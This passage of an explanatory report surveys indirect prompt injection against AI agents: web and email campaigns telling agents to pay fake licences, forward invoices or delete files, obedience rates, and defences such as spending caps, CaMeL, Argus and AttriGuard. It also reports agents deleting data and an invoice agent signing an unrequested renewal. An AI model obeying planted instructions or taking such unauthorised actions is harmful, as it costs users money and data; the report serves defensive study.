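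Azure DevOps is the hardest of the three to fix because a developer who works on six projects needs access to all six. That access became too wide only when an agent used it while reading something written by a person with access to just one project, and most login systems have no setting to restrict access in that situation. A developer can approximate such a setting by giving the agent a separate login for each project, but then has to manage six logins.

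## Hidden instructions on the live web: how common they are and how often models obey

To repeat the Supabase or Azure DevOps demonstrations, an attacker would have to write somewhere that a particular company's agent reads. But anyone with a website can publish instructions for whatever agents visit, and in 2026 several security teams tried to count how many people do. The counts are easy to misread, because the risk to a user depends on how much planted text exists, how often an agent encounters it, and how often a model acts on it.

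If an agent reads N pages or messages, the expected number of harmful actions is

H = N × e × p

where e is the share of those pages or messages that contain a harmful instruction, and p is the probability that the agent carries out such an instruction after reading it. Surveys of the web are evidence about e, although e also depends on where the agent goes. Laboratory tests estimate p. Either number can be alarming while the other is so close to zero that almost nobody suffers any harm.

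### How much planted text exists

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) give the most detailed count in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the October 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. More than half of the matches were false alarms, such as tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. After manual review, 12,075 real instructions remained, on 9,676 pages.

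That is about one page in 124,000. The pages were on 285 of the 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites) in the sample. Further examples from two services that scan internet servers directly brought the total to 15,387 instructions on 11,722 pages.

These figures are a lower limit. A search for known phrases misses instructions that are disguised or unusually worded, and most of those in other languages. A site could also show its injection only to AI agents and send the archive a clean page.

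Google ran a similar search on several Common Crawl snapshots and published the results in April 2026. Google used its Gemini model to sort the matches by intent, and people checked the results. The number of matches classed as malicious rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

Google gives no totals, so the rise could be from 100 to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. The snapshots also range from 2 to 3 billion pages, and Google does not say whether it adjusted for this. An increase is plausible, since more people now use agents, but a single change over three months is a poor basis for a forecast.

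### What the instructions ask for

Khodayari and colleagues sorted all 15,387 instructions by apparent purpose. Some had more than one, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Apparent purpose | Instructions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Make the model produce nonsense | 8,469 | 55.0% |
| Forbid the reuse of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 26.6% |
| Reveal whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 20.1% |
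| Replace the model's task, with no clear aim | 2,632 | 17.1% |
| Promote a product, person or website | 1,521 | 9.9% |
| Run a disruptive command, such as deleting files | 157 | 1.0% |
| Steal data | 13 | 0.1% |

The most common template, found on 2,722 pages, is a request for random numbers. Of the 13 attempts at data theft, nine were aimed at the operator's instructions to the model and four at other secrets. The study has no category for payments.

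In the Common Crawl sample, website operators rather than attackers in the usual sense had written 80.6% of the instructions, often to keep AI companies from copying their pages. Only 1.8% were in comments or other posts by visitors, where an outsider could reach an agent through a site that its user trusts.

Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported a more threatening mix in March 2026. In its own monitoring data, 14.2% of injections were meant to destroy data, 6.2% to trigger unauthorised transactions, 28.6% to produce irrelevant output and 8.1% to manipulate search results. Unit 42 does not give the total number of injections.

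The deletion share of 14.2% is about fourteen times the share of disruptive commands in the broader study. The most likely reason is that the pages came from different sources, since a security company's data probably contains more malicious sites than a general archive of the web. The two teams also defined their categories differently. The broader study is the better guide to what an agent would find on an ordinary page.

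Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten live pages that the security company Forcepoint found in April 2026. Two contained instructions to send payments, one to reveal an access key, and one to delete files. Most of the others were meant to promote something or to stop an AI from answering. Ten selected examples can't show how common such pages are. They also overlap with Unit 42's examples, since both articles include a page with instructions for agents to send $5,000.

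Sewani believes the repeated wording across sites points to organised tools, but Google saw mostly individual authors running experiments or playing pranks, which fits the evidence better, at least for the web as a whole. Khodayari and colleagues also found heavy repetition, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of the instructions they found. But wording can also repeat because people copy a popular joke, or because website owners copy a paragraph meant to keep AI crawlers away. Google judged the deletion commands it found unlikely to work.

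A survey of text addressed to AI systems could easily count a defensive note as an injection. Unit 42's article, for example, begins by asking AI agents not to follow the examples below.

### How often an agent meets it

None of these studies recorded which pages agents read, so the second quantity is a rough guess. Suppose an agent opens 10,000 pages in a year, chosen at random from the archive. One page in 124,000 is affected, so the agent has about an 8% chance of encountering any planted instruction. Only about 1.1% of the instructions in the table are meant to steal data or run a disruptive command, so the chance of encountering one of those is about one in 1,100.

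Agents do not choose pages at random. Planted text was less common on the 10,000 most popular websites, where many ordinary searches lead, and more common on sites ranked below 100,000. About half of the instructions were in response headers, technical information that a server sends with a page. Software that passes only the page's text to the model would leave those out.

Common Crawl skips most social media and pages that require a login, so it would have missed a post like the one that emptied Grok's wallet. More importantly, attackers can make agents more likely to read their text by pushing a page up the search results for a question agents often look up, or by sending the text to an inbox an agent reads. A single page that agents often read may therefore be more dangerous than thousands of joke instructions on personal websites.

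### A fake licence for three dollars

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a real attempt to do this, which the security company made public in mid-2026. The attacker built a website that looked like documentation for developer software and filled it with search terms to attract people and agents trying to install the software or fix an error.

Hidden text on the page described buying a $3 licence as the routine way to fix the error. An agent could pay by card or send a similar amount in cryptocurrency, and the page then displayed a made-up licence key. Human visitors saw the same payment options, so the site was also an ordinary scam. The attacker had ten GitHub repositories that led to similar sites. One of these sites, which sold running shoes, had already appeared in Unit 42's March report.

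Zscaler tested the page on an agent that could browse the web and make payments, with no spending limit and no real money. It ran the agent on 26 models, and four of them (15%) paid: Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two Llama models that Meta released in 2024. The 15% can't be read as the chance that an agent will pay, because Zscaler does not report how many times it tried each model, and few people give an agent an unlimited budget.

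The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but for larger amounts than the page requested. Zscaler suggests the attacker had used the wallet in earlier scams. The case therefore counts as an attempt, although an agent may have bought a licence by card without anyone reporting it, since card payments would not appear in the wallet.

Some accounts claim more than this evidence supports. Zscaler describes its test results as "measurable real-world impact", although the payments happened only in a sandbox. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an incident summary labelled as AI-generated, reports that the campaigns resulted in financial losses, but Zscaler's article does not identify any victim or lost money. Anyone who counts incidents from such summaries will record losses when the original source describes only attempts.

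The low price would get the charge past a daily limit of several hundred dollars, like Bankr's. An allowlist of payees would stop it. Asking the user before the agent pays anyone new would also stop it, unless the user approves the $3 charge without thinking.

A second campaign in Zscaler's report was designed to get a recommendation from AI systems instead of a payment. A fake copy of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, contained hidden instructions for AI systems to rank it as the official site. When Zscaler also supplied the genuine site, none of the 26 models accepted the fake. GPT-5.4 accepted it when the genuine address was missing from the material, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when the fake page was the only source. Giving an agent the correct address of the user's bank or wallet service is an easy precaution against this mistake.

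### Invoice emails with a second reader in mind

Attackers can email an injection directly to a chosen company instead of waiting for agents to visit a website. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a campaign that combined invoice fraud with injection, which the email security company Sublime Security detected on 22 October 2026. The messages went mainly to financial controllers, who oversee a company's accounts. They carried invoices for about $88,000 that appeared to come from a cybersecurity company, along with a fake conversation that seemed to involve the recipient's own chief executive or co-founder. They also mentioned a 10% discount that was about to expire.

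Besides the content meant for a human reader, the emails contained invisible text telling any AI agent to forward the message and its invoice to an address at the recipient's own company. The attacker apparently hoped that someone in the accounts department would process the invoice as usual and pay it.

This request is much less conspicuous than an order to send money. A finance assistant might forward invoices all day, and a rule that blocks mail to outside addresses would not apply. When Sublime tried the email on several models, some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in their summary, and some recognised the attack and advised the user to report it. Trent does not report that any company lost money, so this too counts as an attempt.

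Trent advises companies to remove invisible characters from emails before a model receives them, and to require a person to approve payments and confirm changes to bank details by phone. The human checks are more dependable because they also protect against the visible part of the fraud.

The security company Barracuda had described a similar email two weeks earlier. Its hidden text was meant to make an AI summary include a fake urgent task to change a supplier's payment details, so that an employee would send money to the attacker (Mascellino, 2026, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*). The agent would not need a payment tool, because the employee would make the transfer. Barracuda recommends human approval for payments and supplier changes, but the approver would need to check the original email or call the supplier, since the summary could be false.

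#### Counting emails is harder than counting pages

Only email companies can search across many people's inboxes, so most of the evidence is what they choose to publish. In June, Sublime's Scholten and Filar (2026) wrote in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* that almost all the injections they had been seeing tried to make AI security tools classify a malicious email as harmless. Emails that try to make an agent act were therefore a small part of what Sublime saw, at least until mid-2026.

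Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* calls a prompt injection "direct" when the email is meant to make an agent do something, and "indirect" when it is meant to mislead a security filter. Most researchers would call both indirect.

Automatic detection can also mistake ordinary phishing for prompt injection. In February 2026, Microsoft (2026) recorded a sharp rise in emails containing a type of invisible character that researchers associate with prompt injection, and the numbers stayed high on weekdays for about three months. The emails turned out to be phishing that used the characters to hide financial words from spam filters, and no AI agent was involved.

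Even if only a tiny share of phishing emails contained injections aimed at agents, there would be many of them. Microsoft detected 8.3 billion phishing emails in the first quarter of 2026, according to Paubox, which provides secure email for healthcare. If one in 100,000 contained such an injection, that would be 83,000 in three months. This fraction is invented for illustration, and the true one could be far lower.

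Injection attacks are also becoming easier to attempt. In July 2026, researchers at the security company Proofpoint found people advertising tools that produce emails and PDF files containing injections, some from about $150 a month (eSecurity Planet's *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*). A buyer would no longer need to understand how injection works, though the advertisements don't prove that the tools work or that anyone has bought them.

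### How often models obey

Khodayari and colleagues also tested 100 different instructions from their collection by asking 13 models to summarise the pages containing them, presenting each page in four formats. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of the 5,200 runs, or about 1.6%.

The models obeyed hidden instructions in 3.9% of runs when the software reduced a page to plain text, and small models did so in 8.0%. The rate was 1.1% when the models received the page's full code or a snapshot of its structure as a browser displays it. These two formats preserve clues that a passage is invisible to human readers, and those clues are lost in plain text.

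The snapshot seems the best compromise for developers. Models obeyed hidden instructions as rarely with the snapshot as with the full code, and only 3.5% of the snapshot runs ended in an error. With the full code, long pages overwhelmed some of the models, and 20.3% of runs ended in an error.

These figures may overstate the risk because the models were only writing summaries. Obeying meant producing a strange summary, not deleting a file. The figures may also understate the risk, because converting a page to plain text normally removes its headers and code comments. Some of the 100 instructions may never have reached the models in that format, which would make the models look more resistant than they were.

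Closed-source models, such as OpenAI's, pointed out the injection in 25.1% of runs, more often than the other groups of models. But in six runs across the whole study, a model identified the malicious instruction and followed it anyway, for instance by switching to German.

Laboratory tests can produce almost any success rate, depending on the set-up. In August 2026, Forcepoint's Gibney reported in *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* that an attack succeeded every time against an email summariser with no safeguards. Gibney prepared that attack as a demonstration, whereas most of the hidden instructions on the web are jokes or warnings that nobody has tested on a model. Barracuda advises removing hidden text before the model receives an email, which would address this particular weakness.

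### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

Since at least 2024, when two widely used benchmarks appeared, researchers have systematically measured how often agents obey injected instructions. InjecAgent consists of 1,054 test cases in which a tool returns text containing an injection. An agent running GPT-4, then a leading model, followed the injected instruction in 24% of them. AgentDojo simulates settings such as a bank, a travel agency and a Slack workplace, where the agent has to complete a useful task despite injections meant to divert it. Researchers can add new attacks and defences to it.

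A fixed set of attacks makes it easy to compare two models fairly, but it becomes less informative with age. Developers can train against the published attacks or similar ones, so a model that resists every attack in the set may still be vulnerable to new ones.

An adaptive attacker changes the text after each failure, as Radware did with ShadowLeak and Paul did with Claude. This succeeds more often than using a fixed list of attacks, so OpenAI's automated attacker is a harder test than an old benchmark.

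Most attackers on the open web are closer to the fixed kind, because someone who puts an injection on a website usually gets no reply when an agent ignores it, and so learns little about what to change. Attackers who practise privately on the same agent are the exception. The low rate at which models obey today's planted text is therefore due to attackers' lack of effort as well as the models' resistance.

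### One try and many

A developer's failure rate usually describes a single attempt, but attackers can try again. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n tries is one minus the chance that they all fail:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 1% and n = 100, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The table also includes the failure rates OpenAI reported for two of its models on indirect injections.

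| Chance per try | After 10 tries | After 100 tries | After 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.77% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 32% | 98% | Almost certain |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Almost certain |
| 0.21% (GPT-6 Astra) | 2% | 19% | 88% |

The improvement between the two models is valuable against a few attempts but much less so against an attacker who can make a thousand.

These percentages describe the attacker's chance of succeeding against at least one target. If a criminal sends one email to each of 100 companies, and each email has a 1% chance of working, there is a 63% chance that at least one works, but each company's own risk is still 1%. A company faces the 63% risk only if its own agents receive all 100 emails.

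Real attempts are rarely independent, as the replayed attacks from the APort Vault contest showed, so the formula overstates the benefit of resending the same email. An attacker who learns from each failure raises p and can therefore succeed more often than the formula predicts.

A success rate after several attempts can't be converted into a single-attempt rate without knowing how much the outcomes of the attempts depend on each other. In Gray Swan's test, attacks on Anthropic's Opus 5 had a 2.0% success rate after fifteen attempts. If the attempts were independent, the single-attempt rate would be about 0.13%. But if the attacks succeeded every time in the same 2% of scenarios and never in the rest, the single-attempt rate would also be 2%. A buyer comparing two models needs to know how many attempts each developer allowed.

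Defenders can also limit the number of tries. Suppose an operator blocks a sender as soon as the system notices an injection, which happens with probability d on each try. If successful attempts go unnoticed, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding is p/(p + d), however many emails they planned to send. Closed-source models flagged roughly 25% of injections in the summary tests. With d at that rate and p at 1%, the attacker's chance is about 4% instead of 63%.

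This works only if the system reports what the model detects and somebody acts on it. Barracuda recommends monitoring for repeated injection attempts, which would serve this purpose. A blocked sender can return from a new address, so the operator would also need to recognise the campaign by its content.

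## What decided how much damage was possible

Better models and limits on repeated attempts make an injection less likely to succeed. The damage from a successful injection depends mostly on the system around the model. The table compares twelve cases. PocketOS and the 48,000 deleted files were accidents rather than attacks, but a limit on an agent's access works the same way whatever led the agent to act.

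| Case | Who could write to the agent's input | Authority it held | Way out | Limit outside the model | Reversible? | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (demonstration) | Anyone who could email the user | Everything the user could open | Image address, relayed by Teams | Link filter and list of permitted servers, both with gaps | No | Researchers' report |
| ShadowLeak (demonstration) | Anyone who could email the user | The connected inbox | Web request from OpenAI's servers | None found on pages opened | No | Researchers' report |
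| The Memory Heist (demonstration) | The owner of a web page | Memory of past chats | Choice of links | Ban on addresses the model composed | No | Researcher's report |
| Supabase (demonstration) | Any customer | Every table in the database | Reply on a support ticket | None in use | No, but the company could replace leaked tokens | Researchers' test |
| Varda (demonstration) | The customer | Booking flights | The ticket itself | No check on the payment number | Yes, by cancelling the booking | Akamai's test |
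| APort Vault with its check (demonstration) | Contest players | Transfers from a simulated bank | Approved recipients only | Check on every transfer | No real money moved | The study's logs |
| Fake $3 licence (attempt) | The owner of a website | A card or crypto wallet | Payment to the seller | None in the test | Depends on the payment method | Zscaler's research |
| Amazon Q (attempt) | Someone with write access to Amazon's code | The user's files and cloud logins | None needed | None known; a coding error stopped the attack | Only from backups | AWS, while investigating a related report |
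| Grok and Bankr (loss) | Anyone on X | The wallet's funds | Token transfer | None that stopped it | Only if the recipient cooperated | Public posts and ledger |
| Cline (loss, injection probable) | Anyone with a GitHub account | The build system | Shared cache, leading to publishing tokens | None between the two jobs | Partly, by a clean release | Researcher's warning; later, a rise in installations |
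| PocketOS (loss, accident) | No outsider | A token that could delete storage | None needed | None on requests from programs | Yes, from the host's separate backups | The company, within a day |
| 48,000 files (reported loss, accident) | No outsider | The user's file permissions | None needed | None | Mostly not | The agent's own report afterwards |

### What made the difference

Writing to an agent's input usually took no more than an email, a post on X or a free GitHub account, and the injection in the bunq test cost its sender two cents. Such open access increases the number of possible attackers but has little effect on how much each can take. The Amazon Q attacker, by contrast, needed a stolen token but could then reach everyone who installed the official release.

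The agent's permissions had more effect on how much could be lost. In the Supabase demonstration, the developer needed only one table, but the agent's credential gave it access to every table.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security teams, distinguishes three measures of possible damage. The "reachable surface" is everything the agent can read, change or contact. The "effective blast radius" is the harm still possible with controls in place. The "maximum completed effect" is the worst thing the agent can finish before another person or system has to make a decision. For example, Copilot can draft an email in Outlook but can't send it without the user, so that tool's maximum completed effect is a draft. EchoLeak did its damage through an image address, which needed no such decision.

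A separate way out matters only when the attacker wants data. Deletion needs none, and a payment tool provides its own.

APort Vault is the only case that tested the same attacks with and without a limit outside the model. With the limit, payments to forbidden recipients fell from 140 to none. Such limits can still fail, as in EchoLeak, where Microsoft had two in place and both had gaps.

In the two accidental deletions, the damage depended heavily on whether there was a spare copy. PocketOS's host had one at another site, but the developer who lost 48,000 files did not.

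Nobody noticed any of the four losses in time to stop the harmful action. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports a concern from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that agents can act faster than people can review their actions. Monitoring can still shorten an attack that takes several attempts. David C suggests watching for failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably have to refine an attack before it works.

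### The most a steered refund agent can lose

Suppose a shop's payment software refuses any refund above $50 and stops paying refunds once the day's total reaches $500. If the agent issues n refunds in a day, of amounts r₁ to rₙ, the total loss L satisfies

L = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ ≤ min(50n, 500) ≤ 500

An attacker who fully controls the agent can therefore take at most $500 a day. The formula doesn't depend on the model or the injection, so this limit holds for all of them.

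The $50 cap on each refund limits the cost of any one mistake. An attacker can still take $500 a day, but that requires at least ten refunds, which gives staff more chances to notice. If nobody notices for 30 days, the loss can reach $15,000.

The bound depends on how the software counts:

- The total has to include every form of refund, such as store credit and replacement goods.
- All copies of the agent have to share one total. Five agents with separate caps could lose $2,500 a day.
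- A "day" has to mean any period of 24 hours. A total that resets at midnight allows $1,000 to leave within a few minutes.

This protection slows the shop's service. A customer owed $80 has to wait for a member of staff. Legitimate refunds also count towards the $500 allowance, so on a busy day some customers will have to wait until the next day, and an attacker who uses up the allowance delays everyone else's refunds.

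A cap also limits only the amount of money involved. OpenAI gives the example of an invoice agent that finds a software subscription about to lapse and renews it so that it can keep working. The supplier and the amount may both be within the rules, but the agent has signed a contract that nobody asked for. Preventing that requires a rule about which tasks the agent may do.

### Narrower access and fewer exits

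Least privilege can leave an agent almost as useful when the task is clear in advance. In *Defense Composer*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 13 defences on the AgentDojo benchmark, separately and in combination. One pair, which marked the boundaries of outside text and restricted which tools the agent could use, reduced attack success from 13.3% to 0.4%. The agent completed 77.5% of ordinary tasks, compared with 80.0% when undefended, and used 40% fewer tokens, probably in part because it had fewer tool descriptions to process.

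Limiting an agent's access is harder when nobody can predict what it will need, or when the user's job requires wide access, as in the Azure DevOps case. Companies tend to respond by granting broad access once and leaving it in place.

Six security agencies from five countries warn against that habit in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). They recommend checking permission at every request instead of only when the agent starts, and issuing credentials for high-impact actions only when needed. Cline has since made a similar change to its publishing credentials. OpenAI notes that stopping an agent in an emergency does not cancel the credentials it has already received, so staff have to cancel those too.

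Limits on outbound traffic protect data even when the model follows an injected instruction. For example, OpenAI restricts which links ChatGPT may open, though this adds warnings and leaves some pages that the agent can't reach by itself. Such a rule covers only web requests, so a company also has to consider which outsiders can read the places where its agent writes, as in the Supabase leak. OpenAI advises putting each control as close as possible to the effect it limits, with payment thresholds in the payment system and rules about code changes in the code repository.

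### Sandboxes and second chances

A sandbox limits damage from mistakes as well as attacks, but it protects only what is outside it. An agent asked to repair a project needs that project inside the sandbox, where the agent can still damage it. Developers also have to test the sandbox itself, as the failure of Copilot's sandbox in the ReLeak attacks showed.

Where an agent must be able to delete things, a delay like Railway's is often a better protection, though it uses some extra storage. But delays don't protect secrets. A company can replace a leaked password, but an attacker who has read a salary file still has the information. Private data therefore needs limits on what the agent can read and send, while there is more opportunity to reverse deletions and payments.

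### Human approval and its fatigue

Some decisions can't be reduced to a rule, such as whether a loyal customer deserves an $80 refund after the deadline. The usual answer is to require a person's approval, which protects only if the agent cannot grant it to itself. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend human approval for actions where mistakes would do serious harm, including system resets and the deletion of critical records. They add that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when approval is necessary.

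Human approval also takes time and attention. If an agent sends 200 approval requests a day and each takes 15 seconds to review properly, the reviewer spends 50 minutes on them. When 199 of the 200 are harmless, many people will stop reading and click yes. A company that requires approval for every action may therefore get less protection than one that requires it only for large payments and new recipients.

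OpenAI recommends showing the reviewer the proposed effect, what it would change and the destination, instead of just the name of a familiar tool. A request to send $80 to an account the shop has never paid is easier to judge than a request to use the refund tool. Even then, someone approving the plumber's invoice would need to know the plumber's real account number, which they may not.

There is surprisingly little measurement behind such a popular remedy, and the APort Vault study never ran its planned comparison with human reviewers.

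### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns several of these ideas into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

If a task needs all three, a person has to approve the agent's actions, or the developer needs another reliable way to check them.

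The rule builds on Willison's lethal trifecta but covers more, because property C includes changes such as payments and deletions. Meta's examples show what an agent loses with each choice. A travel assistant reads the web and has access to the user's private details, so it needs approval before booking anything. A research assistant can read and contact any website, but it runs in a browser with none of the user's logins. A filter limits a coding agent with access to internal systems to material from trusted authors, and a person has to review anything the filter wrongly excludes.

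An agent can also change configuration during a task. It might first research a question on the open web, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files. Developers have to make that switch one-way.

Meta published no test results for the rule, so the evidence for it comes mostly from how the attacks worked. Supabase's agent had all three properties, as did the agents in EchoLeak and ShadowLeak. PocketOS's agent had broad access and could delete data, but no outsider's text was involved, so it could have satisfied the rule and still destroyed the database. Meta itself lists agents' mistakes and excessive privileges among the problems the rule does not address.

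Meta also admits that some valuable agents won't fit, particularly those that run in the background with nobody to approve their actions. It hopes that other AI systems will eventually supervise these agents, which would make their safety depend on a model again.

### CaMeL and the separation of planning from reading

An agent usually reads and plans at the same time, so a stranger's email can change the plan. CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, has the model plan first. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later paper that builds on it, explains the steps:

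1. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a short program for the task. It never sees untrusted content.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs a fact from an email or web page, a second model extracts it. That model has no tools.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with who may read it.
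5. Before each tool call, a policy written as ordinary code examines the arguments and their labels, and allows or denies the call.

In the plumber example, the program might find the invoice, extract the amount and account number, and pay. A stranger's email couldn't add a step to this program, but it might still supply a false account number. CaMeL's labels record that the number came from an email, so the policy can require the user to confirm it. An earlier two-model design by Willison protected the plan but lacked this protection for the values in it.

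The main drawback is reduced flexibility, since many tasks depend on what the agent finds along the way. Researchers disagree about the size of this loss. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all AgentDojo attacks with "comparable task performance". *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) says the loss is modest and likely to shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

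He and colleagues found that CaMeL stopped every attack in their AgentDojo tests but reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 57.6% to 38.0% on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 59.8% to 37.0% on Llama 3.3. CaMeL also used about five times as many tokens.

Better models may help, but they haven't yet stopped CaMeL from reducing how many tasks agents complete. When Kashyap and colleagues ran CaMeL with the newer GPT-5.1 on a different benchmark, completion fell from 98.4% to 77.0%. CaMeL also prevented only 54.8% of the attacks, partly because some came in the user's own request, which CaMeL trusts by design. The agent's main tool was also a command line, which can do almost anything, so it is hard to write a precise policy for it.

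Wen and colleagues tried a looser separation in AgentSys. The main agent sends worker agents to read untrusted material, and each worker can return only values in a format fixed in advance, such as a date or an amount. The main agent never reads the original text but can still change its plan after seeing the results. On AgentDojo, separation alone reduced the attack success rate to 2.19%, and extra checks reduced it further to 0.78%. With both in place, the agent completed 64.4% of ordinary tasks, compared with 63.5% when undefended.

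This looks like a better tradeoff than CaMeL for most office work. But a false account number has the same format as a real one, so payments would still need a check on the recipient.

### Enforcement in the operating system

Commands can reach a file or a network connection only through the kernel, the core of the operating system. Kashyap and colleagues built Argus, a defence that monitors agents at this level on Linux. It needs no changes to the agent or its model.

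Argus first records the user's request and works out what the request permits. If someone asks an agent to fix a failing test, the agent may read and change files in that project and download components from approved sites. Argus pauses risky operations, such as sending data out or deleting a file that existed before the session began, until it has checked them against those permissions. It also tracks sensitive data, so if one command reads a stored password and passes it to another, Argus applies stricter rules to both commands.

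Argus decides clear cases with fixed rules and the rest with a small language model. When it refuses an operation, it ends only the command responsible. The agent sees the failure and can try another way of doing the user's task, but after ten refusals Argus shuts the agent down.

Kashyap and colleagues tested Argus with 126 attacks, running each five times and counting it as successful if it worked even once.

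| Model | Attacks that succeeded without Argus | Attacks that succeeded with Argus | Harmless runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.3% | 38.9% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% | 27.9% | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% | 36.9% | 27.9% |

Argus reduced usefulness on ordinary tasks by an average of only 0.7 percentage points. It did well against attacks that ran unusual commands or stole credentials, but poorly against those hidden in web pages, files and search results, where the harmful operations looked like normal work. For every model except Opus, Argus and the model together stopped only 20% to 47% of these hidden attacks.

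Argus also can't detect false information that an agent writes in a file the user asked it to edit. It would work better against accidents like the 48,000 deleted files, because it identifies each file by the kernel's record instead of its path, so it would still recognise the originals if an agent reached them through a link to another folder. But that accident happened on Windows, where Argus does not run.

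### Tracing what caused a tool call

AttriGuard, a defence by He and colleagues, tests whether the agent would have made the same tool call if the outside text had been less commanding. Before each call runs, a language model rewrites the emails and web pages the agent has read, keeping the facts but turning instructions into neutral descriptions. AttriGuard then gives the agent the rewritten material, keeps all its earlier actions the same, and has the agent choose its next step again.

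If the second run produces the same call, the user's request probably justified it. If the call disappears, the outside text probably caused it, and AttriGuard blocks it. If the second run calls the same tool with different details, another model decides whether the original call still fits the user's task. The original run continues with the full text, so the rewriting can't remove a detail that the agent needs.

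AttriGuard stopped all the fixed attacks on AgentDojo for four different models, using about twice the usual number of tokens. Completion of ordinary tasks rose from 57.6% to 67.4% with Gemini but fell from 59.8% to 54.4% with Llama. There were only 92 tasks, so Gemini's rise amounts to nine tasks and may be partly due to chance. Llama had particular trouble with long travel bookings, because its two runs often differed for harmless reasons.

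When He and colleagues then let an automated attacker adapt to the defence, it succeeded 6.6% of the time against AttriGuard with Gemini, and between 29.5% and 82.0% of the time against other defences that had done well on the fixed attacks. That is a strong result, but 6.6% is still too high for an agent that can empty a bank account. AttriGuard relies on language models to rewrite the text and judge close cases, so it can't offer the guarantee that a spending cap does.

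### When defences get in each other's way

Every design has gaps, and OpenAI and the six agencies recommend layering several. Chen and colleagues found that carelessly chosen layers can make an agent almost useless. One combination of four defences stopped every fixed attack, but the agent completed only 5% of ordinary tasks.

Most of those failures happened because the defences interfered with each other. One might reword or remove text that the next needed to approve a legitimate action. Fixing how the defences passed text to one another raised task completion to 35%, still far below the undefended agent's 80%. When attackers tailored their text to each combination, the four defences together let through 8% of attacks, the same as the pair described earlier.

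A low rate of successful attacks can mean that the agent has stopped working, so buyers also need to see what share of ordinary tasks it completes. Spending caps and recipient lists are less likely to cause this problem, because they don't change the text the model reads.

### Train the model or limit the damage?

Model developers put much of their effort into training models to resist injection, and the Argus results are good evidence for this approach. Claude Opus 4.7 with no outside defence let through 8.1% of attacks, fewer than any of the other three models did with Argus running. Training also helps where nobody can write a suitable rule, and it doesn't stop honest customers from getting their refunds. In the APort Vault replays, models with no outside check paid a forbidden recipient in only 0.18% of runs.

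David C, writing for the NCSC, advises designers to assume that some injections will succeed however well developers train the model. He and colleagues found that strong commercial models resisted well-known attacks but were sometimes more vulnerable than weaker models to unfamiliar ones, which lends some support to this advice. One possible reason is that models that follow instructions better also follow an attacker's instructions better.

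Limits matter so much when the stakes are high because they reduce the amount that can be lost. If an attempt succeeds with probability p and the victim then loses V, the expected loss per attempt is p × V. Training reduces p, and limits outside the model reduce V. We can apply this to a wallet holding $174,000, about the value of the tokens taken from Grok's wallet, using the failure rates that OpenAI reported for two of its models.

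| Protection | p | V | Expected loss per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better model, no cap | 0.21% | $174,000 | $365 |
| Weaker model, $500 cap | 3.77% | $500 | $19 |
| Better model, $500 cap | 0.21% | $500 | $1 |

These rates come from OpenAI's own tests, so the dollar figures are only illustrations. The comparison also favours the cap because a limit on payments is easy to write. Nobody can list in advance the acceptable conclusions for an agent that reads hundreds of web pages to answer a question, so safety there depends more on the model's own resistance to injected instructions.

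The two camps overlap. David C recommends techniques that make injection harder, and the six agencies recommend training models on simulated attacks. OpenAI tells companies to use controls that still work when an agent is mistaken or manipulated.

The sources differ more over how much freedom an agent should have. The six agencies advise using agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data. David C is slightly less strict, suggesting that a language model may be unsuitable if the system can't tolerate the remaining risk. OpenAI expects companies to start with narrow access and expand it as they gather evidence that the limits work.

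The agencies' advice would rule out many of the agents that companies already use, including any that read private email. OpenAI's approach is more realistic for those companies, but OpenAI sells agents and benefits when customers give them more to do. The case for putting outside limits first is strong for payments, deletion and powerful credentials, because the losses are large and the rules are fairly easy to write. Such limits also help when there is no attacker. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC issued further advice in August 2026, recommending sandboxes, human oversight and tightly controlled access, after several incidents in which AI models did things nobody had authorised.
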